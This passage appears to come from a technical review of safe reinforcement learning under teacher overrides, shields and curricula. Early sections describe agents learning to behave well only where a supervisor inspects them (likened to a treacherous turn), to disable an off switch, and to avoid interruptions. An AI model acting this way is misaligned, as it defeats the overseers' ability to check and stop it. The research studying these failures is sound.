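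Empirical Sarsa may also never settle on a policy. Langlois and Everitt construct a case where the teacher overrides the student only if the student is certain to choose one particular action. In that case, the action values learned under any policy favor a different policy.

### Passing an inspection

To test the theory, Langlois and Everitt built a small environment in which the student chooses between a simulated task and a real one. In both, it can complete the task as intended or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task as intended gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw gives 1 more in each case. Before the student acts in the real task, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task and the student receives a reward of −3.

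All 100 training runs of each algorithm gave the same result:

| Algorithm | Task chosen | In simulation | In reality | Reward in the chosen task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor aborts | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Would try to exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Works honestly | Exploits | 3 |

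The evolution strategy found a policy that behaves well only where the supervisor checks. Langlois and Everitt compare this to a *treacherous turn*, in which a system cooperates until it can benefit from stopping. They say Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably the best choices here, despite their low reward, because the repeated aborts make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

Two other experiments used simplified versions of existing grid worlds. In one, a supervisor might stop the student unless the student first disabled its off switch. In the other, the student could drink whisky for a small reward on its way to the goal, but many of its moves then became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

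No algorithm got both right, because in both worlds something changes the student's actions, and each algorithm either accounts for this or doesn't. A designer can fix the whisky problem for Q-learning by recording the action the student proposed instead of the random move that followed. The randomness then counts as part of the environment, and the student learns to avoid it. This works only if the change depends on the student's choice in the current state, so it would not work for a supervisor who inspects the whole policy.

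### Safe interruptibility

The finding that Q-learning can ignore overrides is older. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or get more reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains on half of its trips outside, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The robot may learn to stay indoors, even though the person never meant to discourage it from going out.

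Orseau and Armstrong therefore call a student *safely interruptible* if, in the long run, it learns to act as well as possible on the assumption that nobody will ever interrupt it again. They write the behaviour of an interruptible student as

$$\theta_t I(s)\,\pi_{\text{int}}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1 - \theta_t I(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

where $I(s)$ indicates whether someone has called for an interruption, $\pi_{\text{int}}$ is the policy imposed during it, and $\theta_t$ is the probability that the call takes effect.

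This probability has to stay below 1 while the student is learning, or it might never explore the places where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong let it rise slowly, for example as

$$\theta_t = 1 - \frac{c}{\log t}$$

with a constant $c$ of at most 1. If $c = 1$, the system still ignores about 7% of calls after a million steps. A smaller constant helps, but a stop button that sometimes does nothing is hard to accept in a machine that can hurt people. The slow schedule protects exploration even if someone tries to interrupt the student at every step, so rarer interruptions could allow a faster one.

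"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that ordinary Sarsa is not. In the paper's counterexample, a student can earn 1 per step by passing through a state where interruptions happen, or 0.9 by staying away. If interruptions are frequent enough, Sarsa learns to stay away. Virtual Sarsa solves this problem by drawing the next action in its update from the student's own policy. The paper also extends the result to an ideal agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, although no computer could run the agent.

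Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can be made safely interruptible. Experiments by Langlois and Everitt show that one such method, an evolution strategy, is not safely interruptible, at least in its ordinary form.

Safe interruptibility can also fail when several students share a road. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two learning cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Adam, the passenger in the front car, often brakes by hand, which slows both cars down. He doesn't dare to brake when the rear car is very close, so it learns to tailgate him. If it then snows, Adam can't slow down safely.

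This can happen even if each car uses an algorithm that is safely interruptible by itself, because the rear car learns from interruptions to the front car. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the cars can avoid the problem if they can detect interruptions and discard the affected observations. Cars that observe each other's actions and learn the value of joint actions can use Q-learning without discarding any observations.

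### Which answer a designer should want

For the delivery robot, the better route depends on whether the supervisor stays after training. If the supervisor was only being cautious during tests and will not be there afterwards, the short route will earn 10 points. Q-learning has then learned the better route, while a student that maximised its reward during training will take the long route unnecessarily. If the supervisor stays, the short route earns 5 points, so Q-learning loses 2 points on every trip and makes more work for the supervisor.

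The reason for the overrides also matters. Suppose the supervisor stops the robot whenever a forklift is coming, which the robot's sensors can't detect, and a collision would cost 100. The robot then crosses only when the yard is clear, so its records show that crossing always pays 10. Without the supervisor, the short route would be worth

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-100) = -45$$

Q-learning would still choose it. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes the student observes everything relevant about the state. If the teacher can detect a danger that the student can't, a student that ignores the overrides also ignores the danger.

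While the teacher remains in place, a student that adapts to overrides seems preferable, as long as it adapts by behaving well. Crossing the yard slowly and disabling the supervisor's stop button both reduce overrides and can increase the reward, so the learning algorithm treats them the same. A student may also find situations that its teacher misjudges, as one did with the Blocker in Road Runner. A designer who wants the student to adapt therefore has to ensure that the student can't tamper with the teacher and that behaving well is the easiest way to avoid an override.

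### What to store after an override

Designers make part of this choice when they decide which action to record at each step. If the delivery robot records its proposal to cross even when the supervisor stops it, Q-learning averages the rewards of 10 and 0 and values crossing at 5. The same algorithm then takes the overrides into account and picks the long route.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish four ways to store an overridden step. To compare what the student learns from each, suppose it is driving a car and proposes to hold its speed 50 m from a queue of traffic, but the teacher brakes instead. The student receives 5 points for the rest of the trip, the same as if it had braked by itself. Any penalty for the override is 1 point.

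| What the system stores | What the student learns |
|---|---|
| The proposed action | Holding speed is worth 5, the same as braking |
| The proposed action, with a penalty | Holding speed is worth 4 |
| The executed action | Braking is worth 5; nothing about holding speed |
| Both actions, with a penalty on the proposed one | Braking is worth 5 and holding speed is worth 4 |

If the system stores only the student's proposed action, the student has no reason to brake, because the teacher always does it. Proposing to brake and proposing not to then have the same value, so the student can come to depend on the teacher even if it has learned its values perfectly. A penalty for being overridden makes the values differ, but the student has to try braking to discover its value. If the system stores both the proposed action and the teacher's, the student gets that information from the override itself.

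Penalizing the student for being overridden doesn't always stop it from provoking overrides. Suppose the teacher brakes so smoothly that the rest of the trip earns a reward of 7, while the student's own clumsy braking leads to 5. If the penalty is 1, holding speed until the teacher brakes still earns the student 6, which is more than it gets by braking itself.

The original shielding paper by Alshiekh and colleagues has the student learn from the executed action and either penalize the rejected action or give it the same reward as the action that replaced it. The shield has to stay on with either option. A penalty teaches the student that the rejected action is bad, but the student may still propose it sometimes. With the shared reward, unsafe proposals may well be part of the best policy, which does no harm as long as the shield corrects them.

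If the student submits a ranking of actions, it can learn from several of them at once. For example, if the student ranks three actions and a shield rejects them all and substitutes a fourth, the student can update its estimates for all four.

Storing the executed action is more of a problem for on-policy algorithms, because the student's current policy did not choose it.

Krasowski and colleagues list 20 earlier general-purpose methods with provable safety. Eight store the proposed action unchanged, six add a penalty and two store the executed action. The other four use a special algorithm, have no teacher during training or do not fit the classification.

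### A comparison on two control tasks

Krasowski and colleagues also compared the storage options in experiments. The students had to balance a pendulum or stabilise a simulated drone that moved in a vertical plane. The team used five versions of common learning algorithms, some on-policy and some off-policy, with ten training runs each.

They tested *replacement* with a random safe action, *projection* to the nearest safe action, and *masking*, which works like a preemptive shield.

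All three used the same safety envelope, which allowed for disturbances up to a fixed strength. None of the protected students violated the safety conditions during training. Unprotected students violated them on both tasks, even after their performance had stopped improving.

On the drone task, storing the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest overrides, for both replacement and projection. These students earned more reward on average than the unprotected ones. Using the executed action, alone or together with the proposed one, helped with projection but reduced performance with replacement, most of all with Proximal Policy Optimization, the on-policy algorithm. Replacement substitutes a random safe action, which is often far from anything the student would have chosen, whereas projection makes a smaller change by using the nearest safe action.

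Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend the penalty where possible and advise storing the executed action only when the algorithm is off-policy. They warn that the penalty could fail in other environments if the student finds an unintended way to avoid it.

Projection, which picks the safe action nearest to the student's proposal, did worse on average than replacement. The nearest safe action usually lies on the edge of what is permitted, which often leaves fewer safe actions at the next step. After several unsafe proposals in a row, the student may have hardly any choice left. Small numerical errors also sometimes prevented the computer from finding a safe action. These findings come from two simple balancing tasks, so they may not hold for tasks such as driving in traffic.

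The comparison measured rewards and override rates while the teacher could still override the student. A low override rate is a good sign, but it doesn't show how the student would do without the teacher. A student that needs help on only 1% of steps could still crash on every trip when driving alone, if those steps are the dangerous ones.

### Measuring dependence

In a 2022 study, Hamilton and colleagues tested 880 trained students for dependence on the override, which they defined as needing it to be safe and successful in use. They ran each student 100 times with the override on and 100 times with it off, and looked for a large drop in performance when it was off.

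The main task was to dock one spacecraft with another in simulation. The student started at rest, 100 to 150 m away, and had to come within 20 m at no more than 0.2 m/s. The teacher enforced a speed limit that fell as the student got closer, from about 0.41 m/s at 100 m to 0.24 m/s at 20 m.

The clearest signs of dependence came from two-dimensional docking with an on-policy algorithm and a teacher that switched to a backup controller when a simulation predicted trouble. Each row is an average over ten students:

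| Training | Success with the teacher | Success without the teacher | Violations per run without the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides, no penalty | 0.92 | 0.34 | 148 |
| Overrides, with a penalty for each | 0.73 | 0.46 | 148 |
| Overrides, executed action stored | 0.02 | 0.00 | 90 |
| No overrides, no penalty | 0.73 | 0.27 | 144 |
| No overrides, with a penalty for speeding | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1 |

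Removing the teacher cut success from 0.92 to 0.34 for students trained without a penalty and from 0.73 to 0.46 for those trained with one. In three-dimensional docking, success did not fall for students trained with the penalty (0.89 with the teacher and 0.92 without). On a simpler pendulum task, removing the teacher made no difference to either group.

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with overrides always carries a risk of dependence, and that dependence can arise only in students trained this way. The fourth row of the table casts doubt on the second claim. Students trained without a teacher also did much better with one in the test, and their success rate fell by 47 percentage points when it was removed, compared with 58 for students trained with overrides. Most of the 58-point drop may therefore occur simply because a teacher helps any student that has not learned to control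 its speed. With ten students in each group, the remaining 11 points could easily be due to chance.

A fairer test of whether overrides cause dependence compares how students trained with and without a teacher perform alone. On this test, students with no penalty for speeding did about equally badly, at 0.34 and 0.27. Only the students penalised for speeding learned to dock safely by themselves. They had to break the speed limit during training to learn this, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be with a real spacecraft.

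Students can also have a high success rate while behaving unsafely. When the teacher used an explicit formula for the safety envelope instead of a simulation, unpenalised students in two-dimensional docking succeeded in 85% of runs with the teacher and 83% without it. Their success depended little on the teacher, but without it they broke a speed limit about 155 times in a run that lasted 230 steps on average. Students trained with a penalty succeeded in 89% of runs without the teacher, with about one violation per run, but took three times as long to dock.

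### When the penalty worked

The effect of the penalty varied greatly with the type of teacher. The table below covers only students trained with overrides and a penalty. Each pair of success rates lists the rate with the teacher first, then the rate without. Violations are per run without the teacher.

| Teacher | 2D success | 2D violations | 3D success | 3D violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, explicit envelope | 0.88 / 0.89 | 1 | 0.94 / 0.93 | 1 |
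| Barrier filter, explicit envelope | 0.93 / 0.80 | 153 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 6 |
| Switch, simulated envelope | 0.73 / 0.46 | 148 | 0.89 / 0.92 | 1 |
| Barrier filter, simulated envelope | 0.95 / 0.77 | 156 | 0.03 / 0.00 | 78 |

Only the switch with an explicit envelope produced safe and successful students in both versions of the task. Hamilton and colleagues argue that the student gathers more varied experience with a switch than with a filter, because a switch intervenes only at the last moment, while a filter makes small corrections earlier.

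The size of the penalty may be at least as important. The student lost 0.001 points for each overridden step, but at least 0.1 for breaking the speed limit. In two-dimensional docking with the simulated envelope and a switch, the teacher still overrode penalised students on about 108 steps per run. They lost about 0.1 points for this and earned 1 point for docking, so the penalty gave them little incentive to avoid overrides.

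The explicit switch seems to have applied the larger penalty by accident. Unpenalised students had an average test score of −22.5 even with this teacher on, and only repeated speeding can produce a score that low. The switch was therefore letting some speeding through, and students in the penalised group probably lost 0.1 points or more each time it did. This may partly explain the switch's success. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

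Chance also had a large effect. Students with the same training differed widely, and the team notes that other random starting points would probably have made different students dependent on the teacher. A designer who trains one student and finds that it works without the teacher therefore learns little about whether the method would produce the same result in other students.

Storing the executed action failed badly with the on-policy algorithm, as one would expect from the later advice of Krasowski and colleagues. At most 3% of runs ended in successful docking, whatever the type of teacher. On the pendulum, students trained this way lasted the full 200 steps with the teacher but only 65 on average without it. With the off-policy algorithm, storing the executed action still produced students that kept the pendulum upright with or without the teacher.

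Hamilton and colleagues report that dependence was less common with the off-policy algorithm. But in the docking tasks, its students rarely succeeded even with the teacher, so removing the teacher could not lower their success rate much. Many of them then broke the speed limit hundreds of times per run. The four-legged robots of Cao and colleagues and Mao and colleagues are better evidence for off-policy learning, because they learned from the actions their teachers executed and stayed safe in a short run without a teacher.

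## Withdrawing the teacher

Researchers can mean three things when they call a student safe. *Safe during training* means that the student and teacher together avoid harm while the student learns. *Safe at the end of training* means that the trained student passes a test with the override switched off. *Safe with nobody watching* means that the student keeps behaving safely in ordinary use, over far more runs than any test includes and in conditions the test may have left out.

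A student can be safe throughout training and fail as soon as the teacher is gone. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained simulated robots to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They used a barrier filter that corrected unsafe actions, a penalty for proposing such actions, both, or neither. These are the success rates in 1,000 random test environments:

| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
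|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the student trained with the filter alone did worse than the one trained without any protection. This is clearer evidence of dependence than the docking results of Hamilton and colleagues, although Yang and colleagues give only one figure per method and don't report how much results varied between training runs. The penalty prevented most of the dependence. The student trained with the penalty alone did almost as well as the one trained with both, so the filter's main benefit was safety during training.

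### Curriculum induction

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) plans the teacher's withdrawal from the start. It compares this to teaching a child to ride a bicycle, first with training wheels, then with an adult ready to catch the child, and later with only elbow and knee guards.

Their teacher has a fixed set of interventions. Each consists of a set of *trigger states* $D_i$ and a rule for resetting the student to a safe state outside that set. The teacher only has to choose which intervention to use at each stage of training, and this sequence is the *curriculum*. The teacher does not need to know how to do the student's task.

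Let $D$ be the set of unsafe states, each of which ends the run. The student is safe during learning if two conditions hold:

1. Every unsafe state is also a trigger state.
2. No single action can take the student from outside the trigger states into an unsafe state.

The student then always reaches a trigger state first, and the teacher resets it.

Eventual safety, after the teacher has gone, depends on how often the student needs rescuing. Suppose the real task allows an average of at most $\kappa$ failures per run. During training, the teacher allows at most $\kappa_i$ failures and $\tau_i$ visits to trigger states per run, again on average. A student that meets both limits will also be safe enough alone if

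$$\tau_i + \kappa_i \le \kappa$$

A run with the teacher is identical to a run without one until the first override. A student can therefore fail alone only on runs where the teacher would have stepped in, or where the student would have failed even with the teacher there. If the limit is one failure in 100 runs and the teacher prevents every failure, the guarantee covers only a student that enters states that trigger an override at most once per 100 runs on average.

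To find a good order of interventions, the teacher trains one student after another. It takes each new student through a complete curriculum, records how well that student performs at the end, and adjusts the curriculum for the next. The teacher moves on to the next intervention when the student earns a high enough average return and breaks the teacher's limits rarely enough. A curriculum with $K$ switches therefore has $K+1$ interventions and two thresholds per switch, or $3K+1$ numbers. Turchetta and colleagues search for good values with *Bayesian optimisation*, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and next tries a curriculum whose predicted performance is high or very uncertain.

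In their first experiment, a student had to cross a 10-by-10 grid without falling into a lake. It moved in the intended direction 80% of the time and sideways otherwise. Two soft resets put the student back where it had been one step earlier, one triggering next to a lake and the other two tiles away. A hard reset sent it back to the start. After training 30 students, the search settled on a soft reset followed by the hard one. New students then learned under each curriculum and took the test alone:

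| Training | Success alone | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised curriculum | 96.0% | 0 |
| Soft reset next to a lake | 85.0% | 0 |
| Soft reset two tiles away | 82.7% | 0 |
| Hard reset | 0% | 0 |
| No teacher | 76.8% | 3,076 |

Students given only the hard reset never explored far enough to reach the goal. Those given only a soft reset got used to recovering from mistakes that would end a real run. The optimised curriculum let students find the goal first and then gave mistakes serious consequences.

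The second experiment was a simulated Moon landing on rugged ground, where the student's sensors did not measure its height above the surface. The teacher could keep the student inside a narrow or a wide funnel above the landing pad. The best curriculum started with the narrow funnel and switched to the wide one:

| Training | Success alone | Failures alone | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|---|
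| Optimised curriculum | 89.2% | 9.9% | 1.7 |
| Wide funnel | 79.2% | 19.1% | 3.5 |
| Narrow funnel | 72.7% | 23.8% | 0.9 |
| No teacher | 88.5% | 9.2% | 1,251 |

The curriculum cut failures during training by a factor of about 700, but after training its students failed about as often as students that had never had a teacher.

Finding the curriculum also took 140 students, and the team tested each finished student without a teacher. The failures in the table do not include crashes in those tests. A designer could avoid such crashes on a real machine by finding a curriculum in simulation and reusing it, since the Moon-landing curriculum also worked for students with noisier sensors or a smaller network.

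Other curricula change the task instead of the teacher. Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a sequence of increasingly difficult tasks can itself cause violations during training, so they take safety into account when generating the tasks.

### A threshold that loosens

A teacher can also withdraw gradually by tolerating more risk before it steps in. Huang and colleagues do this in their lane-changing system. Their teacher learned in a simpler highway environment, where it earned reward only for covering distance, so it can drive but has not learned the student's task.

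The trigger is a cost that measures how closely the car follows or is followed:

$$c = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{1.2\,v}\right)$$

where $d$ is the gap in metres and $v$ the speed in metres per second. At 20 m/s, the cost is 0 for gaps of 24 m or more and 0.25 for a gap of 18 m. Once the cost exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the teacher drives until the end of the episode.

After every 4,000 steps, the system updates the threshold:

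$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + 0.5\,(r^* - \hat r)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the recent share of steps driven by the teacher and $r^*$ is a target, 5% in the best-performing version. The threshold $\tau$ must stay between zero and a fixed maximum. If the teacher has not driven recently, $\tau$ rises by 0.025 in one update. After ten such updates, a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.5, and at 20 m/s the teacher takes over when the gap falls below 12 m instead of 18 m.

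This rule reinforces itself. If a student is just below the target, the threshold rises, which leads to fewer overrides and a further rise, even if the student's driving stays the same. If the student is just above the target, the threshold falls and overrides become more frequent. The teacher therefore tends to stay strict until the student has clearly improved, and then to withdraw. This may be sensible, but the override rate then falls partly because the threshold is looser.

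The teacher's influence on learning fades too. The system lowers the value of actions the teacher would rarely choose, but does this less as the student gets better at meeting its safety limit. It also gives less weight to teacher steps that the student would be unlikely to take, and the share of teacher steps in each training batch falls with the intervention rate. These are the results in medium traffic:

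| Policy | Reward | Crash ratio | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 30.4 | 1% | 18.8 m/s |
| Student before training | 16.3 | 75% | 20.3 m/s |
| Student after training | 47.3 | 1% | 21.8 m/s |
| Trained with a fixed intervention setting | 47.0 | 6% | 19.3 m/s |
| Trained without the teacher's effect on values | 47.2 | 2% | 21.4 m/s |
| Trained without reweighting the teacher's steps | 47.0 | 5% | 20.1 m/s |
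| Trained without any of the three | 37.3 | 39% | 20.1 m/s |

The student matched the teacher's crash ratio while driving faster, and adapting the threshold seems to have helped. But each random seed had only 100 test drives, so a ratio of 1% means about one crash per seed. When Huang and colleagues replayed recorded US highway traffic around the student, it crashed in 9% of drives. The recorded cars could not react to it, which may explain some of these crashes. Their theory bounds how far the pair's return can differ from the teacher's, but it does not guarantee safety.

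### What a falling intervention rate means

A human teacher can withdraw by stepping in less often. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system in which an operator corrected robot arms often at first, then less and less, until the intervention rate reached 0%. In the final tests, the robots succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials on each individual task, such as inserting a memory module.

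The separate test matters because success during training includes runs that the human rescued. Luo, Xu and colleagues make this point about a competing method whose training curves probably overstated its success. *ReF-HIL* (2026) tests finished policies without human intervention, while *GAINS* (2026) treats a low intervention rate late in training as a sign that the robot can complete its tasks alone.

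The intervention rate may fall because the student has improved, or for other reasons, such as the student avoiding difficult situations, as the simulated lander did by staying away from the ground. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* measures how misleading a low rate can be by finding the largest difference in true reward between policies with the lowest possible intervention rate. This difference is zero if the teacher overrides every departure from the best action, but if the teacher blocks only one bad action in one state, many useless policies are never overridden. A test of readiness therefore has to measure success at the task as well as overrides.

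A low intervention rate may also mean that the overseer has stopped paying attention, as the operator in Tempe had. Or software may have taken over the corrections, as with the robot arm of Lin and colleagues, so the student still gets a lot of help even though humans rarely intervene. The rate also depends on the trigger's settings, so *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) recommends reporting intervention rates with details of the detector.

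A high correction rate can also mislead. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026), on training drones to fly through mazes, notes that a correction does not necessarily mean a collision was coming, because the safety ellipse leaves out some safe actions.

A better measure is the share of runs with at least one override or failure. It follows from Turchetta and colleagues' argument that the student's failure rate without the teacher can't be higher than this share, provided that conditions stay the same, the student has stopped learning, and it behaves the same whether or not the teacher is present. The share of steps under the teacher's control gives no such limit.

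Even a perfect record leaves some uncertainty. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give surgeons a simple rule for this: if something has not happened in $n$ cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about $3/n$. The rule comes from solving

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

After 1,000 independent runs without an override or failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%. A fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day could still average three failures a day. For the 100 successful trials with a robot arm, the limit is 3%. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

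The runs also have to resemble the student's future work. A thousand trips on the same dry road provide little evidence about ice. A collision is hard to overlook, but a near miss is counted only if someone notices it. If the overseer would notice only half of them, 1,000 runs with none reported are compatible with a near-miss rate of up to 0.6%.

### Whether to withdraw at all

Safety proofs usually cover the student and the override together, which is one reason to keep the override. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that an unfiltered policy does not inherit the filter's guarantee, so the filter has to stay. In Yang and colleagues' navigation test, removing the filter raised failures from 10 to 73 in 1,000 runs, even for the student trained with both filter and penalty.

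The override can stay in place without limiting the student's performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a student trained and used with the same filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also keeps the filter the same, so that robots playing competitive games learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. In such a system, the student's dependence on the filter does harm only if the filter fails.

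An override needs sensors, computing time and a model that remains accurate, or a person's constant attention. If the student often proposes unsafe actions, repeated corrections can also take the system far from what the student was trying to do.

Sometimes the teacher is unavailable after training. Turchetta and colleagues give the example of motion-capture equipment that prevents collisions during training. Yang and colleagues trained a humanoid robot to climb stairs with a simulated filter that used the position of the next stair. The real robot could not see the stairs, so it could not have run that filter. The robot climbed steps 0.3 m high without the filter, while one trained without the filter and penalty caught its feet and stumbled. Yang and colleagues add that humanoid robots have little computing power to spare and that noisy sensor readings make a filter harder to use.

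The drawback of withdrawing the teacher is that safety then depends on what the student has learned and on how well the tests matched the student's later work. A failure rate that may be acceptable for a robot that can stumble without hurting anyone could be far too high for a car.

A designer can also withdraw one teacher and keep another. In the HIL-SERL experiments, a low-level controller still limited the robot's commands in tasks that involved contact after the human operator stopped intervening. A person may be able to withdraw much earlier if a shield or backup controller remains in place.
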